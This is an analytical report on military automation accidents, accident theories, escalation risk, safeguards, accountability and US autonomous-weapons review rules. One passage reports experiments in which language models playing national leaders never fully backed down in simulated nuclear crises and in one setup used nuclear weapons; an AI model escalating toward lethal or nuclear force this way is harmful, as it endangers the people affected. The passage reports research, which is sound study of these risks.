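In September 1983, a new satellite warning system reported that five American nuclear missiles were on their way to the Soviet Union. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, reasoned that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. Sunlight on clouds had caused the false alarm. Defense One (2015) presents this as evidence for keeping a person in the loop. The incident supports that conclusion mainly because Petrov's reason for doubting the alarm did not come from the satellites, whereas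 an officer who had only rechecked their data might have confirmed the alarm.

The F/A-18 shootdown may show the opposite. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 report that a Patriot operator approved the shot "without independent scrutiny" of the available information. Hawley says the battery fired automatically, but on either account nobody independently checked the target before launch.

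CNAS also argues for keeping people involved because thousands of people will almost never make the same mistake in the same way, whereas a flaw in one copy of a program is usually in every copy. This is a good argument against relying on two identical computers to check each other, but it is weaker when applied to people who have learned the same drills. An Army investigation criticised Patriot crews for "trusting the system without question", so replacing one crew with another might not have changed the decision.

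### Three explanations for accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow used the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 to illustrate his idea of "normal accidents". In CNAS's summary, a leaking seal let moisture into unrelated equipment, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that showed this. A pressure valve then opened correctly but stuck open, and its indicator also failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

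Perrow argued that in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, small faults will inevitably combine into accidents nobody foresaw. In a complex system, parts affect one another in unexpected ways. In a tightly coupled one, a failure spreads before anyone can step in. In his theory, careful people can make these accidents rarer but can't prevent them. Such systems are also hard to control, because tight coupling requires central control to deal with fast-spreading trouble, while complexity requires decisions by people on the spot who understand the system.

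High-reliability theorists reply that some organisations run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. These organisations train people thoroughly, study near misses and let experts take charge in an emergency. The theory predicts that accidents will happen mostly where training or safety habits are poor.

CNAS's example is SUBSAFE, a programme the US Navy began after losing the submarine USS Thresher in 1963. From 1915 to 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. In the following 40 years it lost one, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Other advances in submarine design may explain some of the improvement. SUBSAFE also covers design, materials and construction, so its record reflects more than well-run crews.

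Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Machine Failing* that both theories start too late, because they focus on what happens once a military has the software. He blames "waterfall" development, in which contractors settle the requirements and then design, write and test the program in sequence. Its users have little say until near the end, when changing the basic design costs too much. One study he cites found that 70 to 90 per cent of safety-related decisions in military aviation were made at the concept stage. His theory predicts accidents from faults that someone had already noticed or could have foreseen.

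Ding contrasts these failures with the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when more than 120,000 people left by air. The planning software came from Kessel Run, a US Air Force unit that develops programs in short cycles with frequent advice from users. The software began to fail because it could not handle so many flights. Within 12 hours, developers had made several fixes with users' help.

### How the accidents fit

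Ding tested the three explanations on Vincennes, the 2003 Patriot shootdowns and McCain. The table also includes Dhahran, which he discusses briefly, and Jarrett and Gettysburg, which he does not cover.

| Accident | Unexpected combination (Perrow) | Poor training or practice (high reliability) | Earlier warning or design flaw (Ding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Possibly, if the track number changed aircraft | Yes | Yes, no display of climb or descent |
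| Dhahran, 1991 | Hardly, as a fix already existed | Little evidence | Yes, two weeks' warning |
| Jarrett, 1991 | No, a simple chain of events | Unclear | No public evidence |
| Tornado, 2003 | Partly | Yes | Yes, exercises had exposed IFF problems |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Yes | Yes | Partly, a battery elsewhere had seen false tracks |
| McCain, 2017 | Partly | Yes, and the crew were exhausted | Yes, confusing controls |
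| Gettysburg, 2024 | Yes | Yes, little time with the group | Yes, by Eyer's account |

The last column fits poorly with Perrow's theory, because in six of the seven cases someone had noticed a relevant problem beforehand. On McCain, for example, sailors regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident. This count looks more damning in hindsight than it is, because a large force knows about thousands of faults and most never hurt anyone. But an accident is foreseeable if engineers have already written the fix. Perrow's theory is also hard to disprove, since any accident fits the claim that one will happen eventually.

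High-reliability theory explains Gettysburg's shortage of practice well, but it fits Dhahran badly, because a better crew could not have shot at a Scud that the computer had lost. McCain is also awkward for the theory. High-reliability theorists value experienced operators who can work around an unhelpful procedure, but when McCain's captain did something similar by avoiding automation he found confusing, he switched off safeguards he needed.

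Ding's argument explains Jarrett least well, because the gun did what its designers intended and nothing public suggests that sailors had complained about it. Gettysburg fits the argument only in part, because better software would not have given the crew the strike plan or the eight days of joint exercises they missed.

Ding's preferred remedy, frequent updates, also carries a risk. Updates let developers fix faults quickly, but each one creates combinations that nobody has tested, and a hurried patch can leave old and new code side by side, as Skeel believes happened with Patriot. Kabul is weak evidence that this risk is manageable for weapons, because it was one operation and a failure might have left an aircraft without refuelling support rather than sending a missile at one. Ding accepts that continuous changes may not suit nuclear command systems.

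### From the flash crash to a "flash war"

Opposing forces' systems can also interact in unforeseen ways, and the two sides can't test them together first. The usual comparison is with the stock market on 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of leading American shares, lost nearly 10 per cent of its value in minutes. Regulators concluded that an automated program had completed a sale in 20 minutes that would normally take several hours, and that high-speed trading programs reacted by driving prices down further. Other investigators disputed this. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and independent researchers found several likely causes.

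Scharre, who has written widely on autonomous weapons, fears a "flash war", in which rival systems react to each other faster than people can intervene. He told 80,000 Hours that each side has to go faster to keep up with the other. Neither side will share its algorithms, so neither can find out how the two sets will interact. Stock exchanges now have "circuit breakers" that stop trading in a share if its price moves too fast, but Foreign Policy (2018) points out that battlefields have nothing similar.

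The comparison with trading programs makes a sudden exchange of fire plausible, but it gives less reason to expect a whole war. Trading programs can place another order in milliseconds at almost no cost. Missiles take minutes to arrive, launchers run out of them, and a government can still decide not to retaliate after the first clash. The danger of machine-speed escalation seems greater in cyber and electronic warfare, where a defender who waits for a person to decide may lose before the decision is made. A short clash between weapons could still kill people, which would put leaders under pressure to retaliate even if they had enough time to think.

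### RAND's wargame

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) examined this danger with a wargame set in a future East Asia. China faced the United States and its allies, including Japan, and both sides had large numbers of AI and autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, based in Japan, describes the main moves:

1. The United States launches a cyberattack that cuts a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI adviser. It has little effect because the carrier is not very modern.
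2. Japan and the United States exercise near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences on full autonomy. China only watches.
3. China's AI directs a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American side sees no point in this, and the blockade fails.
4. China stops Japanese civilian ships from leaving port and sinks an uncrewed cargo ship.
5. Japan and the United States send forces to hunt submarines, and China shoots down their uncrewed aircraft.
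6. Japan and the United States sink a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
7. China fires missiles at both fleets, which suffer casualties and withdraw.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in its wargame. It also found that players changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. Using the settings this way in a crisis is risky: in the second move, the change achieved little as a signal but gave the ships' missile defences more freedom to fire.

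RAND also judged escalation less likely when people made the decisions and machines faced the danger, as was mostly the case on the American and Japanese side. It judged escalation much more likely when these roles were reversed, as they mostly were on the Chinese side. But the side that relied more on people to make decisions also kept losing the initiative.

The sequence of moves points to misunderstanding as a cause more than to speed. The American side could not tell what the one-ship blockade meant, and China may have seen attacks on uncrewed craft as low-risk because nobody died. The side that relied more on human decisions then took the first lethal step. A person in the loop can prevent an accidental shot but can still misread an action and deliberately respond to it.

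One game can show that a chain of events is possible but not how likely it is. Different players might have accepted the loss of the cargo ship. Neither China nor the United States had deployed such forces on a large scale in 2020, so the players also had to rely on assumptions about how the machines would behave.

More recent experiments use language models as players. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The simulation had a small chance of replacing a model's chosen move with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew it was an accident. This is a good imitation of a malfunction during a crisis. No model backed down completely in any game, although some reduced the level of violence.

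In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) got a different result. Their AI players avoided war in two versions of a border crisis, then used nuclear weapons in a third, where one side had an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a list, so the researchers could not tell which difference between the experiments mattered. Neither experiment tested weapons that react to each other in seconds. Together, the experiments suggest that a system's instructions may affect escalation as much as its speed does.

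### What the safeguards can do and what they cost

| Safeguard | Evidence that it works | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Joint testing after each upgrade | Indirect, from SUBSAFE | Delays the upgrade, not the shot |
| Displays of sensor health | Mostly design arguments | Seconds of attention |
| Independent identification | Individual cases, such as Petrov's | Seconds or minutes per target |
| Firing limits | Strong in logic, little measurement | Slower defence against a large raid |
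| Tested stop procedures | Some, from Patriot and stock markets | Little until someone uses them |

Joint testing has the advantage that its delay comes before the battle. But a test report may not change how people use a weapon. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, set rules for a new AI-enabled weapon in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. They varied what they told the teams about the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training, but neither had a statistically significant effect on the teams' choices. In the next stage, the weapon misfired and killed members of a Chinese maritime militia. With 48 teams, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but the result suggests that a force should lock out untested modes instead of just briefing commanders about them.

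A display of sensor health can warn operators before automation fails. Cowen and Williams describe an uncrewed boat with seaweed around its propeller. The software adds power to hold the boat's speed, so everything looks normal until the engine reaches its limit. They want the display to show that the software is compensating and how fast the problem is growing. They work for a contractor in this field and report no trial of the idea on such a boat. More warnings can also make matters worse. Three Mile Island's control room had about 2,000 alarms, and the crew of USS John S. McCain ignored fault notices on a crowded screen.

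The most direct way to guard against shared bad data is to identify targets independently. The US military's C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds fired at bases, has two safeguards. Software tracks friendly aircraft and marks a no-fire zone around each one. A person then confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. CNAS considers this division of work close to ideal but gives no error rates. One operator said that the person "just presses the button" to authorise the shot, which could describe either a real check or a formality.

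Waiting for better identification is easier when a machine is at risk instead of a person. A 2019 report that Brookings cites recommends letting an uncrewed system move closer or hold its fire, even at the risk of losing it. This works for a drone on patrol, but not for one that must stop a missile before it hits a crewed ship.

Firing limits reduce the damage when identification fails. If a weapon fires a missile every four seconds and an operator needs 18 seconds to notice a mistake and stop it, the weapon will have fired five missiles by then. Requiring approval after every two missiles would cut this to two. But if each approval takes 18 seconds, firing ten missiles at a real attack would take 92 seconds instead of 36.

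Limits on automatic fire also fail if they depend on how the system identifies a target and the system gets it wrong. Brookings reports that after the 2003 shootdowns the US Army allowed Patriot crews to engage aircraft and cruise missiles only in manual mode. They could still use automatic mode against ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles. Patriot had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 a ballistic missile, so this rule alone would not have required manual mode for either. A limit on the number of shots avoids this problem because it applies however the system labels the target.

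Stop procedures work best when someone can reach the weapon. CNAS notes that crews on ships and bases can physically disable a weapon beside them, while a remote operator usually depends on software that the same fault may have affected. An uncrewed boat's engine cut-off should therefore work without its software, and crews should test it before every exercise. CNAS also credits Patriot crews with halting the system in 2003 before it hit more aircraft, though the two shootdowns were ten days apart and had different causes. Stop procedures also have limits. Stock market circuit breakers interrupt sudden falls but don't prevent them, and more than 1,000 tripped on one day in August 2015.

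The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law wants similar circuit breakers for military AI. Unlike an exchange, which can halt trading for everyone, each side in a conflict can stop only its own systems. CNAS (2024) proposes agreed measures to prevent clashes between American and Chinese uncrewed craft. Breaking Defense reports that experts who played a related tabletop game concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules even if China refused them or broke its word. Their conclusion is expert opinion based on a game, not evidence from real encounters. One side can reasonably adopt rules on keeping a safe distance by itself, because doing so carries little risk. Pausing fire alone is riskier, because an enemy who learns how long the pause lasts can time an attack accordingly.

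## Who answers for a failure that spans several systems

A ship's captain may approve a launch because a track is labeled hostile. Another ship may have assigned that label, and a contractor's software may have displayed it. If the track turns out to be an airliner or a friendly jet, everyone involved can blame someone else. States, commanders, individuals and suppliers are held responsible under different rules, so one accident can lead to separate verdicts.

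### Four kinds of responsibility

| Who answers | What an accuser must show | Why a fault between systems makes this harder |
|---|---|---|
| A state, under international law | Its forces or agents acted, and the act broke a duty to another state | Allies may have supplied the track, the software and the launcher |
| A commander | The commander failed to prevent a breach by subordinates, or chose a weapon without due care | Each subordinate may have acted properly, and other units may hold the warning signs |
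| An individual, under criminal law | The person did something forbidden with the required state of mind | No single person may have known enough to see the mistake |
| A manufacturer or programme office | A defect or careless decision caused the harm, and no immunity applies | Each product may meet its specification while the connection fails |

The state is usually the easiest party to hold responsible. It answers for what its armed forces do, so a claimant doesn't have to find out which operator or program caused the mistake. Showing that the act was unlawful is harder, because lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaks the law. State responsibility rarely matters for friendly fire within one country's forces, because a navy that shoots down its own jet has normally wronged no other state.

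Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires commanders to act against breaches by subordinates that they know about or have enough information to expect, and to take feasible precautions when choosing weapons and methods of attack. An autonomous weapon is not a subordinate that can commit a crime, so if it picks the wrong target, the main question is whether the commander should have used it in that place and mode. The Cove points out that Australian commanders may have to answer for recommendations from software they "neither built nor reviewed", and that Australia has published no standard for judging them. Armed forces also have their own rules, which often make it easier to hold a commander responsible. The US Navy, for example, can remove a captain over a loss of confidence without proving an offence.

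Criminal guilt is harder to prove. Although some courts accept recklessness, war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and a sailor who sincerely believes that an airliner is an attacking fighter usually has neither. National military law can also punish carelessness. But on Gettysburg, the sailors on watch when the ship fired did not know that the IFF equipment was unreliable, though some other sailors did.

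A manufacturer answers for a defective product, and a programme office, the government team that buys and upgrades a system, answers for what it ordered, accepted and left unrepaired. Suppose one supplier's IFF equipment can take three seconds to deliver a reply, but another supplier's combat system discards replies after two. Both products may still meet their contracts. If one office wrote both specifications, it looks responsible, but if two offices wrote them, it is less clear who answers for the mismatch.

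### Vincennes: a censure letter and a medal

| | Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot, 2003 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official view of the decision to fire | Prudent, given what the captain had heard | Tornado: within the rules. F/A-18: soldiers broke launch procedures | "Neither reasonable nor prudent" |
| Known discipline | One letter of censure, later withdrawn | None reported | Unspecified "accountability actions" |
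| Publication | After seven weeks, with most names removed | Summaries in 2004 | After nearly a year, heavily redacted |
| Designers and buyers | Aegis cleared, with better displays recommended | Criticism of equipment and training, but no sanctions reported | Software repairs, but no sanctions announced |

Fogarty recommended no disciplinary or administrative action against anyone, according to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). General Crist nonetheless issued a letter of censure to the captain's main adviser on air defence, who had passed on the false report of a dive without checking his own screen. The letter was supposed to stay private and off the officer's record. Crowe argued that publicity had made this impossible, and the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, had the letter withdrawn. Captain Rogers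 later received the Legion of Merit for his time in command and took over a tactical training group, as the Los Angeles Times' *Rogers Steps Down as Vincennes Skipper* reported.

The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports Carlucci's view that none of the crew's errors was crucial by itself and that even together they did not decisively change the picture. He argued that the aircraft would still have counted as "assumed hostile" without the false F-14 label. He and Crowe mainly blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gun battle.

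Carlucci's argument about the label has some merit, but the same reasoning could excuse everyone in a failure with many causes, since each person can say the result would have been the same without their own error. It is also hard to reconcile with Fogarty's opinion that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data. If Fogarty was right, the errors together did affect the outcome.

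Crowe acknowledged that the inquiry did not focus on the policy of sending an Aegis cruiser into the Gulf, and he defended the policy as the best protection against Silkworm missiles. But Fogarty wrote that the Navy's tools for distinguishing friendly from hostile aircraft were designed mainly for the open ocean, and that in the Gulf its weapons could often react faster than its sensors could evaluate a contact. The officials who chose the ship for those waters therefore bore some responsibility, even if the Silkworm threat justified their choice.

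The inquiry corrected the Pentagon's first public account. Crowe had said that the airliner was diving and outside its air corridor, but both statements were wrong, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over the shootdown. *Availability of the Judgment Fund for Settlements With Foreign Countries*, a US government legal opinion, says that Washington had offered the families ex gratia payments, which involve no admission of legal liability. The court's *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* (1996) records that the two governments settled and dropped the case. The court never ruled on whether the shootdown was unlawful. Under the settlement, the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims would receive $61.8 million, an average of about $249,000 per victim.

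### The Patriot crews and the captain of Gettysburg

The American investigation into the Tornado shootdown cleared the Patriot crew. The British board listed eight contributory factors, but different organisations controlled them, so the list was more useful for preventing another accident than for assigning responsibility for this one. No official or contractor appears to have answered publicly for the IFF problem that exercises had already exposed.

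Captain Justin Hodges left Gettysburg on 30 January 2025, while the investigation was still under way. News reports say he was "relieved", which in the Navy can mean only that a successor took over. *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident Turns over* (2025) reports that he had commanded the ship since February 2023 and that the Navy called his departure regular and on schedule. According to the Washington Times, the redacted report does not say whether he was fired for cause.

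The Navy was more open about another captain in the same strike group, announcing that it had removed the commander of the carrier Truman over a loss of confidence about a week after the ship hit a merchant vessel. U.S. Fleet Forces Command repeated this in its summary of the investigations but mentioned no such removal on Gettysburg. Hodges's departure is therefore weak evidence that the Navy punished him, although it may have penalised him in another way.

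The public can't tell who was punished or how, because the Navy redacted the names and penalties. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had taken accountability actions "across all the operators involved", according to TWZ. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'* quotes the officer's examples, which ranged from withdrawing a sailor's watch qualification to procedures under military law. The officer felt no obligation "to publish those results to the world" and did not say whether anyone who had bought, tested or accepted the ship's software faced consequences.

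There are reasons for some of this secrecy. Junior sailors have a claim to privacy, and witnesses may speak more freely if they don't expect to be named in the news. But secrecy can also weaken trust within the force. Marine Corps Times reports that the aircrew were upset by an apparent lack of accountability, which investigators gave as a reason accounts of the shootdown reached social media. Kirk Lippold, who commanded the destroyer USS Cole when al-Qaida attacked it in 2000, told Task & Purpose that the public and lawmakers need to know who was held accountable.

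Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, made the most unusual statement when he signed off on the investigation. He wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group, given the state of its equipment and the proficiency of its crews. He said that an accurate assessment would have led to more questions and better support. This is the right kind of admission for a failure that spans several systems, because the risk came from a combination that no single ship's captain was well placed to see. The Navy has not said whether he faced any consequences.

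### A gap in responsibility, or blame for the wrong person

Critics often argue that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap. In an influential 2007 paper, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that if such a weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it, there may be nobody whom it is fair to punish. He reasoned that programmers may have warned users about the weapon's limits, commanders may be unable to predict its choice of target, and punishing a machine makes little sense.

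The anthropologist Madeleine Elish worries that the wrong person will be blamed when an automated system fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the system's operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" that protects the technology, because the nearest human takes the blame despite having had little control.

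In an essay for the Lieber Institute, Michael Carey replies to the first argument that a commander who uses an autonomous system is using a weapon and keeps all the legal duties that come with it. But he adds that responsibility means little unless it attaches to a judgment the commander actually makes. An operator who approves targets in seconds, he writes, may only be "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". This is close to Elish's complaint.

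Carey would therefore hold commanders responsible for choices they make in advance, such as which doctrine an Aegis ship follows against each kind of threat. He also cites a proposal by David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, that commanders set the weight software gives to each legal consideration and that a log record who set it. This would identify a responsible person, but holding that person responsible would be fair only if they understood what the weights did in practice.

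Elish's argument fits some of the three cases better than others. After Vincennes, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that blame had fallen on the operators and not on Aegis. However, none of them was left with even a letter of censure. They also had more control than the operators Elish has in mind, because people made the identification and decided to fire. The argument fits the Patriot cases badly, at least for the Tornado, since official findings protected the crew who fired.

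The Gettysburg case fits Elish's idea of a crumple zone best. Investigators found fault up and down the chain of command but blamed the captain most heavily, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG deployment*. Eyer's account of faulty software delivered without warning also supports Elish's reading. But the fit is imperfect, because a pure crumple zone would have shielded both the equipment and the admiral from blame, whereas the investigation described the IFF problem and an admiral accepted part of the responsibility.

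The cases also suggest that the accountability gap has less to do with autonomy than proponents of the idea think. Even if a Patriot battery fired on the F/A-18 automatically, as Hawley says, commanders had chosen its settings and an officer had given the order that led it to fire. Investigators could ask who chose those settings and who should have told the officer about them. Those people could have been held accountable, but the public never learned whether they were. Greater autonomy could widen the gap by making systems act in ways that nobody could reasonably have predicted.

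Carey's reply is therefore right in principle but incomplete. Commanders remained responsible in all three cases, but only Wikoff is known to have publicly accepted blame for risks that had built up across a force.

Ramos (2026) describes a simpler case in *We Shot the Wrong People*. In Afghanistan in 2009, his snipers, his machine-gun team and intercepted enemy radio messages all supported the same conclusion, so he authorised his Ranger platoon to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that it was his decision and his responsibility. He now argues for keeping people in lethal decisions in ground combat, although he thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped him. Accepting blame was admirable, but in a mixed force, an inquiry that stopped once someone had accepted blame could leave the next crew with the same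 false data.

### When a person wrongly overrides a machine

In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp want people to be able to step back in and control an autonomous weapon, partly because a commander who can't even turn it off can't fairly be held responsible for what it does. But a person may also stop a weapon that was working correctly. Jensen and Sharp would hold that person responsible unless stepping in was justified in the circumstances, whatever the result.

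The last condition is important because inquiries tend to cover only one kind of mistake. Suppose a ship's gun on automatic selects 95 missiles and five friendly aircraft as targets over several months. An operator stops the gun eight times, saving four of the aircraft but also mistaking four missiles for aircraft. If one of those missiles hits the ship, there will be an inquiry into that override. There may be none into the overrides that let four aircraft land safely, because nobody may realise that the aircraft were in danger.

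If the Navy punished the operator for the missile without considering the aircraft, the next operator would have good reason never to touch the switch. Jensen and Sharp expect people to hesitate anyway, and more so as the machines become more accurate. An inquiry should therefore judge a failure to step in by the same standard as a wrongful override. The Gettysburg investigators did something similar when they found that the admiral should have prevented the second shot.

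A fair judgment depends on what the person knew, how much time they had and whether anyone had explained the system's faults to them. Echo Battery's officers held their fire on supposed missiles the day after the F/A-18 shootdown. If one of the missiles had been real and killed soldiers, the decision might still have been reasonable, given Patriot's record of false tracks. An operator who stopped a gun on a hunch, without looking at the track, would have a much weaker defence.

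A person can also override a machine by attacking something the machine would not have attacked. Responsibility is clearer then, because the person chose the target. The Vincennes incident comes close to this, but the crew disregarded altitude data from Aegis; the system had not recommended holding fire.

### The records an inquiry needs

| Record | What it could settle | A problem in an earlier case |
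|---|---|---|
| Control modes, with the time and author of each change | Whether a person or a machine began the attack | Accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown conflict, and the battalion's recorders were not working |
| Sensor health | Whether a missing IFF reply meant anything | Gettysburg's watch did not know about its IFF fault |
| Shared tracks, with the source of each identity | Which unit introduced an error | Investigators had no data tapes from the ships around Vincennes |
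| Software versions | Which known faults a unit had that day | Skeel's account of half-updated code at Dhahran rests on later inquiries |
| Orders and spoken reports | Who said what, and when | Witnesses disagreed about the altitude reports on Vincennes |
| Displays and operators' actions | What the person deciding could see | Investigators could not recover the captain's console actions on Vincennes |

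Vincennes is the best recorded of these cases, and the head of the Navy's Aegis programme office at Dahlgren called the data as good as any his analysts had worked with. The analysts could trace the airliner's climb in detail. But the ship's display system kept no data they could extract, so they could not determine the most important thing, which was what the captain, his air defence adviser or the tactical action officer did at their consoles.

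Investigators also need records from other units. They had no tapes from USS Sides, so they could not use that ship's own data to check Rogers's later claim that Sides had misnumbered the airliner. The British warship HMS Beaver supplied recordings of the radio warnings, which helped confirm that Vincennes had sent them.

Older systems may lack the records needed to reconstruct a person's decision. Storage was scarce when engineers designed them, and the designers may have wanted data mainly for repairs. Adding a recorder can mean modifying and retesting equipment that already works. An old data link may also send only a label, such as "hostile", without the evidence behind it. A new drone that logs everything it receives from an old ship would then still have no record of the ship's radar data.

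The recorders also need a common clock. The false reports of a dive began only 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire. If two units' clocks had differed by half a minute, the decision could have appeared in their logs before the report that supposedly influenced it.

The Cove proposes that units keep a record of each strike that software recommended, including the model, its confidence score, the checks people made and any doubts about its training data. Its main example is Lavender, an Israeli database used to help identify targets in Gaza. Journalists reported that officers approved some recommendations after about 20 seconds, but the Israeli military rejected the journalists' figures as baseless. The Cove concludes that either the procedures were inadequate or the military had not documented them well enough for independent review.

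### Courts, contracts and secrecy

Families of the Flight 655 victims tried to get American courts to examine the design of Aegis. In *Nejad v. United States*, before Judge Tashima, the families of four passengers sued the government and 12 defence contractors. In another suit, a group of relatives alleged that the Navy had operated Vincennes negligently and that Aegis had design defects. Both suits failed. In the second, an appeals court held in 1992 that the law barred such claims over combat, whether against the government or the manufacturers.

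*Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors*, a Congressional Research Service report, explains that contractors may also escape liability if, among other things, the government approved reasonably precise specifications and the equipment met them. This makes sense when the government chose a risky design. But in a mixed force, every supplier might pass that test even though nobody had specified how the products should work together. If an accident happened in combat, the government could be immune as well.

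Secrecy can end a case before a court reaches these questions. The estate of a sailor killed in the 1987 attack on USS Stark sued the makers of the ship's defences, including Phalanx. In *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics* (1991), an appeals court upheld the suit's dismissal because the evidence was a state secret. The court had a serious reason, since an enemy could have used details of how Phalanx failed, but the ruling meant that no jury heard whether the system had been defective.

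Contracts can also weaken a supplier's reason to find faults early. According to TWZ, Navy officials praised the contractors for quickly repairing Aegis after the Gettysburg shootdown, but the officials did not say whether any supplier had to pay for its own mistakes. If the government pays for both the software and its repair, finding a fault late may cost the supplier very little. But the government should pay if its own requirements caused the fault.

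The Navy could say more about who was responsible without naming junior sailors or revealing weaknesses that an enemy could use. The 1988 report removed most of the crew's names but left their posts, so readers can see what job the person who made each mistake held. In a similar account of Gettysburg, the Navy could state whether it penalised anyone in the programme office or only people on the ship.

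## What the rules require of a force that mixes old and new weapons

The US tries to prevent unintended attacks mainly by requiring officials to review and test a weapon before troops use it. The main rules are in Directive 3000.09, whose latest published version dates from January 2023. The Congressional Research Service notes that US policy doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 rewrite clarified the process without adding major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) also saw no radical change and called the result inadequate.

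### Two reviews before a weapon enters service

The Department of Defense requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, and it sets out what they must verify each time. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three at both stages. The third is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

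| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, its displays and the training allow for it |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist | Realistic tests are complete, and engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour |
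| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

"Fielding" means operational use, no matter how the force bought the weapon. A prototype that troops take to war therefore needs approval, but one they use in an exercise does not.

A weapon is not exempt just because it is old. Suppose a 1980s missile attacks only ships an officer has picked out. If engineers add a seeker that searches for any ship of a certain class, the missile becomes autonomous, and the modification needs both reviews unless an exemption applies.

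However, the review process starts only when someone proposes to develop or field a weapon or a modification. If new software on shore begins to choose targets for an unchanged missile, nobody has proposed to modify the missile. Command networks such as IBCS and Maven can therefore change how a force uses an old weapon without triggering a review of it.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, so the public can't easily tell how the process works in practice.

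### When a change requires another review

A modified version of an approved weapon needs new reviews if it differs "substantially" in any of five respects, because the earlier approval then doesn't cover it. The table applies these five criteria to a hypothetical drone approved for attacks on warships in the open ocean.

| What changes | Probably needs new reviews | Probably does not |
|---|---|---|
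| Algorithm | A new model for recognising ships | Faster code with identical results |
| Mission | Hunting ships instead of defending a convoy | Defending a larger convoy |
| Environment | A strait full of fishing boats | Another stretch of open ocean |
| Targets | Trucks on a coastal road | Another warship of similar shape |
| Enemy countermeasures | Decoys that imitate warships | More of the jamming that testers already tried |

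The directive doesn't define "substantially", so officials have to judge borderline cases. A service can ask a Pentagon working group whether a weapon needs review, but it doesn't have to.

Reviewing a change of environment makes sense, because the Navy sent Vincennes to the crowded Gulf with identification tools designed mainly for the open ocean. But if the ship used the missiles that hit Flight 655 only against targets its captain approved, they would have counted as semi-autonomous, so this rule would not have required a senior review of them.

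### Retesting after an upgrade

The testing rules apply to more weapons than the senior reviews do, including semi-autonomous weapons and autonomous weapons that are exempt from review. Before a weapon enters service, testers must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which can include effects that appear only when several parts run together. After the first operational tests, any further change must be checked to ensure it hasn't weakened critical safety features.

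The amount of retesting after a change depends partly on whether the change affects the system's "operating states", meaning the conditions it can be in. A state transition matrix records how the system can move between these states.

Suppose the software on the uncrewed boat in the earlier task group has two states. In one, the boat selects targets and an operator on the cruiser can veto each shot. In the other, which begins when the data link fails, the boat holds fire. An update that helps the boat recognise a new type of drone leaves both states in place, so a limited set of tests may be enough. An update that lets the boat keep firing after the link fails adds a state and changes the matrix. DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons testing office, can then order tests of the new state and a new operational test of the whole system.

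These larger tests depend on DOT&E's decisions. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The services would still have to retest their own weapons, but fewer people outside the services could judge whether the retesting was sufficient.

### Weapons that skip the senior reviews

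Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed platforms against attacks that come very fast or in large numbers
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some jammers

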